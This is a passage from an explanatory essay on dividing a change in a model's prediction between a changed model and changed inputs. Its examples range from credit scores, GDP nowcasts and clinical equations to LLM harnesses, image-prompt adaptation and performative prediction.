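In the first row, the model predicts 1.2 for March, so the actual figure of 3 exceeds the prediction by 1.8. In the second row, it predicts 1.92, so the same figure exceeds the prediction by only 1.08. The third row keeps the old parameters for both data steps, but the correction has no effect because this model gives February no weight once it has a figure for March. New and corrected data can therefore interact even though every prediction is a weighted sum of the data, because adding one figure changes the weights on the others.

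In April 2019, the parameters contributed so little that the order probably made no practical difference, but this is not always the case. MishTalk's *Nowcast GDP Estimates Rise Slightly Due to "Parameter Revisions"* (2017) quotes the New York Fed's highlights for 6 January 2017, which attributed most of that week's rise in the estimate for the fourth quarter of 2016 to parameter revisions.

The New York Fed also has software for a different family of economic models. DSGE.jl's *Forecast Decomposition* describes a function in that software that uses the same three categories. The function can optionally check that the parts add up to the total, but this roughly doubles the running time. It cannot handle certain changes in a model's structure, such as a new monetary policy rule, so "re-estimation" there means new parameter values in an otherwise comparable model.

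Adding up weekly tables can divide a change between releases and revisions differently than a single comparison of the start and end dates would. Between 8 March and 5 April 2019, the second-quarter nowcast rose from 1.51% to 1.95%. Summing the four weeks gives 0.357 points for releases, 0.076 for revised data and 0.004 for parameters. Suppose the agency first published a retail sales figure in March and corrected it in April. The weekly tables would count the original figure as a release and the correction as a revision. A single comparison of 8 March with 5 April would count the corrected figure entirely as a release, because the series had no value for that month on 8 March. The weekly version suits readers who follow the nowcast every Friday, since each number matches a change they saw.

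### What Hayashi and Tachi added, and the relaunched nowcast

The New York Fed's table has a line for every new release but only one line for all data revisions and another for all parameter changes. A reader could see that revisions had added 0.074 points, but not whether they were to retail sales or factory orders. Hayashi and Tachi (2021), in *The nowcast revision analysis extended*, provide a method for breaking down both totals by variable. They applied it to estimates of American GDP growth between the first and second quarters of 2020, when the pandemic struck. Earlier open-source software by Charles, De Antonio Liedo and colleagues had already treated the unexpected part of a data revision as news, alongside new releases.

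In principle, one can break down the parameter effect by variable, because a nowcast from a linear model is a constant plus a weighted sum of the data. New parameters change the weights, and multiplying each change in weight by the variable's value gives that variable's contribution. The breakdown depends on each variable's zero point, as the borrower's did when the company counted debts repaid instead of debts outstanding.

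The pandemic also disrupted the nowcast, which the New York Fed (2023) suspended in September 2021 and relaunched on 8 September 2023 with a model that handles extreme data better. The economists now re-estimate the parameters once a quarter and update the nowcast every Friday. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, reconstructed the nowcasts the new model would have produced in earlier years and measured where their movements came from. Parameter revisions accounted for 6.3% of the movement in 2017–2019 and 19.0% in 2021–2022. The total movement per quarter was also more than five times as large in the later period, so the movement from parameter revisions grew about 17-fold. Their "parameter" category now includes updates to the adjustments for outliers, which can change between the quarterly re-estimations.

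The relaunched nowcast comes with two weekly charts, which a post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, explains. One shows the estimate over time, with bands meant to contain actual growth with probabilities of 50% and 68%. The other uses bars to show the contribution of each category of data. The post describes the sum of the bars for the week's news as the total weekly change, which is a simplification if parameters or older data also changed. In the reconstruction, for example, the re-estimation of 1 April 2020 added a special factor for the pandemic, which lowered the second-quarter estimate from 1.4% to −2.2% before the large surprises in the survey and employment data arrived.

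## What counts as the model and what counts as the input

So far, the credit file has been the input and the scoring program has been the model. But real scores come from a chain of steps, and a company can draw the line between input and model at several points along it.

Suppose an applicant earns $50,000 in both years. Before scoring, the company's software standardizes the income by subtracting a reference mean and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely incomes vary. The standard deviation stays at $10,000, but the reference mean rises from $40,000 to $50,000. The scoring step awards 20 points per standard deviation above the mean. The applicant's income was one standard deviation above the mean and now equals it, so the score falls by 20 points.

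| | Model share | Input share |
|---|---|---|
| **Input is income in dollars** | −20 | 0 |
| **Input is standardized income** | 0 | −20 |

In the first row, standardizing is part of the model, and the input didn't change. In the second row, the input went from 1 to 0 while the scoring step stayed the same. The interaction is zero in both rows, so the order doesn't matter.

The effect is harder to spot when more things change. Suppose the applicant's income also rises by $10,000 to $60,000, and the new scoring step awards 30 points per standard deviation, so the score goes from 20 to 30. If the input is income in dollars, the symmetric split attributes +25 points to the input and −15 to the model. If the input is standardized income, it attributes 0 to the input and +10 to the model, because the applicant is one standard deviation above the mean in both years.

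The simplest solution is to treat the reference mean as a separate cause. The shares are then +25 for the income, −25 for the reference mean and +10 for the scoring step. Anyone who wants only two shares can add the reference mean's share to either the income's or the scoring step's, which gives the two splits above.

If the company has to report only two numbers, where to draw the line between model and input depends on the question. The applicant supplied a dollar figure and has no control over the mean, so telling the applicant that "your income" caused the 20-point fall would be misleading. But if the mean went up because all prices rose by a quarter, the same $50,000 buys less than before, and the standardized figure reflects a real change in the applicant's circumstances.

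### Measurements that have already been through a formula

Lung clinics measure how many liters of air a person can force out in one second and express it as a percentage of what an equation predicts for someone of the same age, sex and height. The older equation also uses ethnicity, and the newer one doesn't. In *Spirometry thresholds for clinical trial eligibility*, Bokobza, Le Sayec and colleagues (2025) applied both equations to the same measurements from 8,182 people with cystic fibrosis in the UK. On average, switching to the newer equation raised the percentage by 4.4 points for white patients and lowered it by 7.6 points for the 21 Black patients. Individual changes ranged from −18 to +12 points.

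Many trials accept only patients between 40% and 90%. At the 90% limit, the new equation would make 701 white patients ineligible and eight other patients eligible. To a trial team that receives only the percentage, the patient would seem to have changed while the rule stayed the same. If the input is instead the measurement in liters, the patient has not changed, and the new equation accounts for the whole change in eligibility. Bokobza and colleagues attribute the change to the equation, which seems right for a trial, since the limits are meant to select patients by their health.

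The Kidney Failure Risk Equation uses age, sex, a urine test and an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. A separate equation computes that estimate from a blood test, and some European researchers want to replace that separate equation. Créon, Magnani and colleagues (2026), in *Similar predictive performance and clinical utility of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation*, cite earlier work in which the old and new estimates differed by a median of about 5 units, but by up to 25 for some people. Guidelines recommend the risk equation for patients whose estimate is between 10 and 60 units, so a difference of 25 is half the range.

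Among 27,125 patients in Stockholm, the replacement barely affected how well the risk equation identified those who later needed dialysis or a transplant. A hospital that checked only overall performance might not record the switch, even though one patient's predicted risk could change a lot with the same blood sample and the same risk equation.

### Prompts, documents, tools and settings

In a language-model system, there are even more places to draw the line between model and input. Suppose somebody types the same question in March and in June and gets different answers. The operator may have changed the *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions for the model. A search step may have added different documents, or a tool the model called, such as a web search, may have returned something new. The decoding settings, which control how the system picks each word from the model's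 probabilities, may also have changed. Researchers call the software around the model its *harness*.

| What changed | If the input is the user's message | If the model is only its weights |
|---|---|---|
| **System prompt** | Model | Input |
| **Retrieved documents** | Model | Input |
| **Tool results** | Model | Input |
| **Decoding settings** | Model | Neither |
| **Weights** | Model | Model |

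Decoding settings fit neither side in the last column because they don't affect the probabilities the weights return for a given text. Retrieved documents can change because someone edited them or because the search software selected different ones. If an employee asks about travel allowances and the answer changes because the company rewrote its travel policy, calling that a model change would send engineers looking for a fault that doesn't exist. If the search software started returning the wrong policy, the fault is in that software, not in the weights.

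In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the weights:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks before answering.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
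- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers.

Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected. Whether the effort setting counts as an input depends on the customer. Claude Code sends the setting to the API with each request. Developers who write such requests themselves choose the setting, so for them it is an input. For a Claude Code user who never opened the settings, it is part of the product.

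The third change arrived with a new model, Opus 4.7, so anyone who upgraded that day got both at once. Anthropic later tested the system prompt by removing lines from it, and on one evaluation the new line caused a 3% drop with both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. Because the drops were equal, the line and the model didn't visibly interact on that evaluation, and the order of the two changes doesn't matter there.

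Harnesses and models often interact. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. They report that six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other on a coding benchmark when they shared a harness, while moving one of them to a different harness raised its score by 9.5 points. They recommend either keeping the harness the same or testing several models in several harnesses and reporting the interaction.

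Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three harnesses and also reran them with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did simply running the same setup again. This is a good reason to distrust harness comparisons based on one run. They still found large effects for particular pairs. These are the pass rates for two models and two harnesses on a larger set of 445 tasks, averaged over two runs for DeepSeek and taken from the first run for Qwen:

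| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 81.8% | 83.6% |

A team that moved from Qwen in mini-SWE-agent to DeepSeek in OpenCode would gain 4.3 points. If the harness counts as part of the model, all 4.3 points are attributed to the model, since the tasks are the same. If the harness counts as part of the input, the symmetric split attributes +8.0 points to the model and −3.7 to the harness. The interaction is 11 points, probably because Qwen's answers often hit a length limit and OpenCode doesn't continue them.

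An agent's stored history is especially hard to classify as model or input, because an earlier model may have written it. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) reports experiments in which one model starts a series of sessions and another takes over. Weaker models generally did better after a stronger predecessor than when they had handled every session themselves. In one web-shopping test, two models scored about 50 points apart on their own, and the weaker one gained about 35 points when it took over from the stronger one. Such a history is an input to the new model, but any change attributed to it is partly due to the old model's work.

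The remedy is the same as for the reference mean. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a study of agents that prepare neuroscience data for reuse, tested a newer model, a revised prompt and a different harness as separate changes. The newer model and the revised prompt both improved the results. The different harness made no significant difference to one model's results but made another's worse. An operator who records the version of every component can also test each change separately and group the components afterwards, although five components, each with an old and a new version, require 32 combinations.

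### When the old record lacks what the new model needs

Sometimes a model can't be replaced without also changing its input. *DynaHarness* (2026) replaced a robot system's planning model with Claude Sonnet 5 and kept everything else fixed, but the new model came with its own harness. That harness used three turns and about 74,600 tokens (words or word fragments) of prompt per call, compared with one turn and about 4,000 tokens for the old model. The paper therefore calls the comparison "not a pure model swap".

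In credit scoring, the usual obstacle is a missing field. Suppose the new model uses rent payments, but the borrower's file from last year doesn't include them. Three of the four predictions (600, 630 and 700) are unaffected, because the old model doesn't use rent payments and this year's file includes them. The fourth, the new model's prediction on the old file, depends on how the company fills in the missing data.

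| What the company does about last year's rent | Y(new, old) | Model share | File share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impute an average rent record** | 640 | 55 | 45 |
| **Mark it as missing** | 620 | 45 | 55 |
| **Collect last year's receipts** | 660 | 65 | 35 |
| **Decline to split** | Unknown | None | None |

Every extra point in the missing prediction moves half a point of the symmetric split from the file to the model.

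Imputing means filling in a guess. If the guess is an average rent record, the result partly reflects a typical renter instead of the borrower. Copying this year's rent record into last year's file assumes that the borrower's rent payments didn't change, so rent can't contribute to the share of the change attributed to the file.

Marking the field as missing leaves the old file unchanged, but makes sense only if the developers trained the new model on records with missing fields. The share of the change attributed to the file then includes the effect of recording rent for the first time, even if the borrower had paid on time for years. The borrower would reasonably object to calling this effect a change in their finances.

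Collecting the receipts comes closest to answering the borrower's question, but it takes time and the old records may no longer exist. If nothing narrows down the missing prediction, the honest choice is to decline to split the change, though the company can still report the input-first split, which doesn't need that prediction. If every plausible rent record gives a score between 620 and 660, it is better to report that the model's share is between 45 and 65.

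*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) gives some theoretical support for marking gaps. It proves that if a model can see which values are missing, a change in the pattern of gaps counts only as a change in the inputs, because the relationship between the marked inputs and the outcome stays the same. This holds if the gaps are independent of the person's other data, or depend only on fields that are always complete. It can fail if doctors order a test because of something they noticed but didn't record. If their ordering habits change, a missing result means something different, and the model has to change too.

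Fields can also disappear. A clinic that stops recording ethnicity can't run the older lung equation on its new patients.

### Predictions far outside the training data

A model can return a number for an input outside the range of its training data, and the split between input and model can then depend on untested behavior. Suppose the old model's data stop at incomes of $100,000, and a borrower's income rises from $100,000 to $200,000. The new model, trained on a wider range, returns 650 at the lower income and 700 at the higher one. Two possible old models fit the old data equally well, and both return 650 at $100,000. At $200,000, one continues its upward trend and returns 700, while the other levels off and returns 650. With the first, income accounts for all 50 points of the change. With the second, income and the model account for 25 points each.

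The problem is worse if researchers have no program to run and must estimate the old relationship from data. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of how much the relationship changed is undefined if some new cases fall where there were no old ones, because the old relationship there could be anything. Their alternative pairs old cases with nearby new ones and compares the outcomes within each pair.

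This makes the measure well defined, and it serves their purpose of bounding a model's errors. It is less suitable for dividing up a change because it lacks the dummy property. Suppose the outcome equals the input in both periods, and all inputs move from 0 to 1. Each pair then has an outcome of 0 and an outcome of 1, so the measure gives a change of 1 even though the relationship between input and outcome stayed the same.

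### Impossible mixtures of old and new

Some of the mixed files that a fine split needs can't exist. Suppose a file records whether the borrower has no open debts (x₁) and whether the total owed is zero (x₂). The two are always equal in real files, and both go from 0 to 1. The old model returns x₁ and the new one returns x₁·x₂, so they agree on every real file:

| | Model | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
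| **Coarse split** | 0 | 1 for both together | |
| **Fine split** | −1/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 |

The model's share of −1/6 comes entirely from an impossible file, in which a borrower has no open debts but still owes money. This doesn't violate the dummy property, because Budhathoki and colleagues require a zero share only if the two models agree on all inputs, including impossible ones. The Owen value makes the model's share zero, but it still uses the impossible file to divide the credit between x₁ and x₂. The safest fix is to switch features together if they constrain each other.

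SHAP has a similar weakness, since it combines one person's features with other people's. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict from census data whether people earned over $50,000, then adjusted it to hide its dependence on sex. The adjusted model made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the standard method gave sex a share of zero. In another test, they built artificial outliers in which five of 20 features were abnormal. The standard method failed to give those five the largest shares in a quarter of cases when there was little noise, and in two-thirds when there was more.

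*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label pictures with many random black pixels as dogs. A method that blacks out pixels may then explain the prediction for a real picture of a dog by how the classifier handles black pixels. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that the shares can be highly misleading even for a model that is perfect on realistic data, if the model behaves differently on unrealistic data.

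Frye and colleagues propose filling in unknown features only with values that are plausible given the known ones. Models that agree on all realistic data then get the same explanation. But the method needs a population to define what is plausible, and it can give a share of the attribution to a feature the program never reads if that feature is correlated with one it does read. This is useful for detecting hidden discrimination, but it would confuse a borrower who wants to know which entry in the file moved the score.

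### Emergency patients without laboratory results

The emergency department study from the first section involves both a missing feature and a changed model. Siddappa and colleagues used 78,475 visits to one American hospital and made every prediction three hours after arrival. By then, 83.4% of visits had laboratory results. The original model used other data, such as age and vital signs. The updated model added the laboratory results and an indicator of whether a visit had any.

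Any retraining changes the predictions for some patients, so the researchers also retrained a model with only the old inputs, using the same data as for the update. The difference between the two new models shows the effect of adding the laboratory data. They repeated the comparison over ten random splits of the patients.

Their one proposition explains how patients without new data can change places with each other. In a linear update, the score is

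w·x + (indicator weight)·h + v·(h·z) + constant,

where x is the old data, z is the laboratory data, and h is 1 for patients who have results and 0 for those who don't. For two patients without results, the middle terms are zero and the constant cancels, so their order depends only on w, the weights on the old data. If the original model was linear too, any change in their order must come from a change in those weights.

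The weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41 in the model for hospital admission, the largest shift of any feature. Older patients were more likely to have had tests, so the laboratory data probably replaced part of the information that age had provided. Patients without results lost that information and had no laboratory data to make up for it. Among pairs of such patients that the original model had ordered correctly, the update reversed 5.7%, compared with 4.0% after retraining. Adding text from X-ray reports, which didn't improve predictions, caused almost no extra reversals. Laboratory data also caused almost none in most experiments with boosted trees, which can treat tested and untested patients separately.

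The alert lists changed much more, including with boosted trees. Each test set had about 889 admitted patients without laboratory results. The top-20% list from the first section included about 167 of them (18.8%) after retraining but only 38 (4.2%) after the update. For each of these patients it lost, the list gained about three admitted patients who had results.

To find out why, the researchers added the indicator and the laboratory values separately:

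| | No laboratory values | Laboratory values |
|---|---|---|
| **No indicator** | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| **Indicator** | 9.6% | 4.2% |

The symmetric split of the 14.6-point loss attributes 8.3 points to the indicator and 6.3 to the values. The indicator matters because doctors tend to test sicker patients, so the model learned that an untested patient is probably at lower risk. This was accurate on average. Of the patients without results, 22.7% were admitted, and the update's prediction of 26.7% was closer to that rate than the retrained model's 33.9%. In a second experiment, which predicted intensive care or death, almost all of the loss came from the values, so removing the indicator isn't a reliable fix.

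Changing the list worked. Siddappa and colleagues kept the update's scores but set separate thresholds for patients with and without results, so that each group received the same share of alerts as it had after retraining. The list then included 18.7% of admitted patients without results. It included 38.1% of all admitted patients, compared with 38.4% for the plain update and 35.9% for retraining.

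The researchers wrote down four predictions before repeating the main tests on 100,000 visits to a second hospital, and all four held. The catch rate for admitted patients without test results fell from 22.6% to 4.9%, and separate thresholds brought it back to 22.4%. Using separate thresholds requires somebody to choose each group's share, and keeping the old shares also keeps any unfairness in them. At the first hospital, separate thresholds caught slightly fewer Black patients without results than retraining did (11.7% compared with 14.2%). The updates were simulated, so the study shows missed alerts but not harm to patients. Doctors may also order tests because they already expect to admit someone, in which case the model partly learns the doctors' intentions.

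### When other people's data change the output

One of the less successful remedies raises a new problem for attribution. The researchers kept the original model's scores for patients without laboratory results and used the updated model only for everyone else. The untested patients' scores therefore did not change, but the list included only 13.9% of the untested patients who were later admitted, because tested patients now ranked above them.

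Suppose a doctor reviews only the patient with the highest predicted risk. Anna's risk is 30% and Ben's is 20%. Then a new laboratory result raises Ben's risk to 50%, so the doctor reviews him instead of Anna. Neither the model nor Anna's record changed, so the dummy property requires each to get a share of zero. Completeness requires the shares to add up to Anna's loss of the review. No rule that divides this loss between only the model and Anna's record can satisfy both properties, because her rank also depends on Ben's record.

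The solution is to treat other patients' records as a third cause, which here accounts for the whole change. A full split needs eight lists, one for each combination of old or new model, old or new record for the patient, and old or new records for everyone else. If the lists were made on different days, the other patients may be different people, so the hospital has to work out where today's patient would have ranked among yesterday's patients.

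It takes less work to split the change in the patient's own score as usual and report separately how far the cutoff for the list moved. The cutoff summarizes everyone else in one number, as the reference mean did for the applicant who earned $50,000. If the company recalculates that mean from its current applicants, that applicant lost 20 points because other people's incomes rose.

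## When the new input is a response to the new model

So far, the borrower's repayments and the company's new model have been separate events. But the new model subtracts 20 points per debt instead of 10, so the borrower may have paid off the debts because of the update. In that case, the borrower would still have three debts and a score of 600 if the company had kept its old model, so the update caused the entire 100-point change.

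The symmetric split still attributes 45 of those points to the file, and it isn't wrong. It depends only on the four predictions, which don't show why the file changed. To find out what replacing the model caused, we have to compare this year with a version of it in which the company kept the old one.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a treatment works partly by changing something else. In *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) describe a trial of a program that gets smokers to quit. Quitting might prevent heart attacks partly by preventing high blood pressure and partly in other ways, and the researchers want to separate the two effects.

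The usual definitions come from *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992). The *pure direct effect* is how much a person's outcome would change if they joined the program but their blood pressure stayed where it would be without the program. The *total indirect effect* is the further change when their blood pressure also responds. The two effects add up to the *total effect*.

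For the borrower, the update takes the place of the program and the file takes the place of blood pressure. If the borrower would have kept last year's file without the update, every effect is a difference between two of the four predictions:

| Effect of the update | Difference | Points |
|---|---|---|
| **Total effect** | Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) | 100 |
| **Pure direct effect** | Y(new, old) − Y(old, old) | 40 |
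| **Total indirect effect** | Y(new, new) − Y(new, old) | 60 |
| **Total direct effect** | Y(new, new) − Y(old, new) | 70 |
| **Pure indirect effect** | Y(old, new) − Y(old, old) | 30 |

The model-first split consists of the pure direct and total indirect effects, and the input-first split consists of the pure indirect and total direct effects. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* adds the word "natural" to these labels. "Total" here means that the effect includes the 30-point interaction, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls the mediated interaction.

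*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) uses the pure versions of the two effects, which are 40 and 30 here and don't add up to 100. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change. Going back to the old file under the new model changes the score by −60, and 40 − (−60) = 100. The direct and indirect effects do add up to the total in what Pearl calls linear models, but the borrower's direct effect depends on the intermediate variable, which can't happen in a linear model.

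In one of Pearl's examples, a firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor needs to know the decision's direct effect, which is its effect without the competitor's reaction. Similarly, this borrower would gain 40 points if the scoring company replaced its model without telling anyone, and 100 if it published the new penalty and the borrower reacted.

### What the borrower would have done anyway

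The borrower might have repaid some debts even without the update. If it would have been one debt, there are three files to consider:

| | Last year's file (3 debts) | This year's file without the update (2 debts) | This year's actual file (0 debts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 600 | 610 | 630 |
| **New model** | 640 | 660 | 700 |

In that case, the update raised the score by 90 points, from 610 to 700. Of these, 50 are a direct effect and 40 come from the two extra repayments. The borrower would have gained the remaining 10 points of the total increase without the update. If the borrower would have repaid all three debts without the update, its effect is only 70 points, from 630 to 700, and all of it is direct.

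So the update caused 70, 90 or 100 points of the change, depending on what the borrower would have done without it. The four original predictions and the symmetric split of 55 and 45 are the same in every case.

The middle column is much harder to obtain than a swap prediction. The company can run both models on any file, but it can't compute the file the borrower would have had without the update. Pearl makes the same point about patients who take aspirin for a drug's side effects. The only way to find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment is to treat the patient, who is then no longer untreated. Data on borrowers whose lender kept the old model can show how many debts people typically repay without the update, but not how many this borrower would have repaid. Sometimes the dates are enough to rule out a response to the new model, as when a borrower paid off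 every debt in March and the company first mentioned the model in September.

Average effects are easier to measure in software than in medicine. Robins and Greenland show that randomizing the treatment alone can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each patient gets both the treatment and the alternative in turn. This is because no patient experiences the treatment together with the blood pressure they would have had without it. With software, researchers can create this combination by randomly assigning people to the old or new model, collecting their inputs, and running each model on the other group's inputs. This is enough to measure the average effects, as long as the output depends on nothing about a person except their input.

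### Half, 70% or 88% of the same improvement

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, run with image generators in December 2023. The final sample had 1,893 online participants, each randomly assigned to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with software that rewrote the prompts. Participants didn't know which version they had. Each saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts aimed at reproducing it. The best-performing fifth of participants received an $8 bonus.

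The same prompt produces a different picture each time, so the researchers generated ten images for each of the 18,560 prompts and averaged their similarity to the target. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that turns images into comparable lists of numbers. Participants with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than those with DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer and reused and refined earlier prompts more often.

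Several weeks later, the researchers ran the prompts from these two groups on both models. They reran the original combinations at the same time, so that any changes OpenAI had made to the models in the meantime could not distort the comparison. These are the average gains over the old model with the old prompts:

| | DALL-E 2 users' prompts | DALL-E 3 users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **DALL-E 2** | 0 | 0.0020 |
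| **DALL-E 3** | 0.0084 | 0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues changed the model first and concluded that about half of the improvement came from the model and half from people adapting their prompts. The same four averages also support two other answers:

| | Model share | Prompt share |
|---|---|---|
| **Model first (as published)** | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.0080 (49%) |
| **Prompts first** | 0.0144 (88%) | 0.0020 (12%) |
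| **Symmetric split** | 0.0114 (70%) | 0.0050 (30%) |

(The paper gives 0.0079 for the prompts; the difference is due to rounding.) The published order suits the question that most interests the researchers, which is how much an organization loses if it upgrades the model but its staff keep writing the old prompts. The organization would lose about half of the gain.

The upgrade caused the whole 0.0164 difference. Participants got their model at random, so apart from chance, the two groups' prompts differed only because their models did. The prompts' share, whether we put it at 12%, 30% or 49%, is an indirect effect of the new model.

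The 88% is less certain than the 51%. The new prompts added 0.0020 on the old model, with a p-value of 0.56, so that gain could easily be due to chance. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.0034, so a true gain anywhere between about −0.005 and +0.009 is compatible with the data. This range includes the 0.0079 that the new prompts added on DALL-E 3, so the interaction may be much smaller than it looks.

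All these figures are averages over different people. No participant wrote prompts for both models, so we can't divide any one person's improvement between the model and the prompts. The shares appear to vary, since the gain from the model alone was larger for weaker performers (p = 0.021), while the gain from adapting prompts showed no clear trend (p = 0.24).

In the third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, and the gain over DALL-E 2 was 0.0069, compared with 0.0164 without rewriting. The researchers inspected the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or changed the meaning. But participants in this group also saw different images and may have written different prompts in response, so the loss is also a total effect, which includes both the rewriting itself and any resulting change in what participants wrote.

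### People can also respond by trying less

An indirect effect can be negative. Jahani and colleagues model the quality of an image as 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort they put into prompts. Each unit of effort costs k, and the user chooses the effort that maximizes quality minus cost, which is

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs).

They write that effort increases with capacity, but under this formula it does so only while θs is less than about 2.7 times k. Beyond that point, a better model makes people put in less effort because the pictures are already good enough.

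For example, let s be 1 and k be 0.1, and let capacity double from 0.4 to 0.8. The user then cuts their effort by a quarter. Quality would have risen from 0.75 to 0.94 with the old effort, but it rises only to 0.875. The direct effect is +0.19 and the indirect effect is −0.06. Replaying old prompts would overestimate the benefit of this upgrade. Prompts got longer in the experiment, which suggests that effort rose, but effort may fall with models that need less guidance.

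### Evidence from newer models

OpenAI released the two image models in 2022 and 2023. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, is the largest replay study of more recent models. OpenAI published it in June 2026. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with one GPT-5-series model and had its successor write the next reply. They used the results to predict how often the successor would misbehave after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

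Replaying old conversations through the new model gives Y(new, old). OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), lists the worry that any release changes what people type, especially if they adapt to what the new model can do. To measure this effect, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and on conversations from GPT-5.2's, then compared the results. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior, the largest difference was a factor of about 2.5. The worst forecast was off by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation didn't match the live system.

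A factor of 2.5 can matter a lot to someone estimating a risk, but it doesn't measure adaptation alone. The researchers didn't assign users at random, and the two sets of conversations come from different months, with different news and school holidays. The saved conversations also contain the old model's earlier replies, so a user who typed the same words to both models would still produce different inputs by the second turn. All the comparisons in this error analysis use the new model, so they can't show what the other order would give.

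Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, looked for adaptation directly in chat logs from 2023 and 2024. Most people settled into a few habitual phrasings within a handful of sessions. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again. This fits the idea that a new model makes people experiment, but these users chose to switch, perhaps because they had new tasks. The study also compared phrasings within the last GPT-3.5 sessions to phrasings across the switch, which span more time, so some of the increase could be ordinary drift.

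People who type their own prompts can adapt to a new model at once, but a stored prompt stays the same until somebody rewrites it. At first, therefore, the total effect of an update on an automated system is the same as the direct effect. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured direct effects for language models that judge search results. With one fixed prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the older version got right.

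Rewriting the prompt doesn't always help. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a system from Claude 3 Haiku to Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic rewriting produced a prompt clearly better than the one written for the old model. One automatic method reduced errors on the main test by making the model decline to answer more often, but accuracy fell on a second test. The indirect effect here was close to zero, unlike in the image experiment, possibly because the old prompt was already carefully optimized, while the participants with DALL-E 3 started from scratch and saw the result of every attempt.

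### Responding to a scoring model

Borrowers have a stronger motive to adapt than people who write image prompts, since a loan may depend on the score. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, gives a general framework for models that change the data they are meant to predict. In its credit scoring example, each applicant with features x chooses new features x′ to maximize

u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x),

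where u is the benefit of having those features under model θ, and c is the cost of changing them.

Suppose our borrower will repay a debt only if doing so earns at least 15 points. Under the old model each repayment would earn only 10, so the borrower keeps all three debts. Under the new model each earns 20, so the borrower repays them all. In this case the update causes all 100 points. If the borrower required only 8 points, they would repay the debts under either model, and the update would cause 70 of the 100 points.

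The split also doesn't show whether the borrower has become safer. *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) mentions applicants who adjust how much of their credit line they use to get a better result from a bank's model. In the procedure that Perdomo and colleagues use, applicants change their features but their outcomes stay the same, so a higher score doesn't mean a lower risk. Under the standard assumption as *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes it, however, the features change but their relationship to outcomes stays stable, so someone with better features is a better risk. The file's share is 45 points in both cases, and a lender has to wait and see who repays to learn which one applies.

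Inputs can change in response to a model even when nobody is gaming it, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. If a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers take that road and the traffic gets heavier.

*Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), divides a new model's average error into two parts. The first is its error on the population as it was under the old model. The second is the change in that error once the population has responded to the new model. A company can reduce the first part by *learning*, which means predicting people better as they are, and the second by *steering*, which means making people easier to predict. A video platform steers if it displays a video prominently because it expects a user to click, and the user clicks because the video is prominent. The survey's division again follows the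 model-first order. The reverse order would require the old model's error on the population that the new model produced.

### When the new input changed the model

Inputs can also change the model, because companies retrain their models on recent data, which include people's responses to the previous version. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that repeated retraining approaches a stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1, where ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β is how strongly the training signal responds to a change in the data, and γ is how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000.

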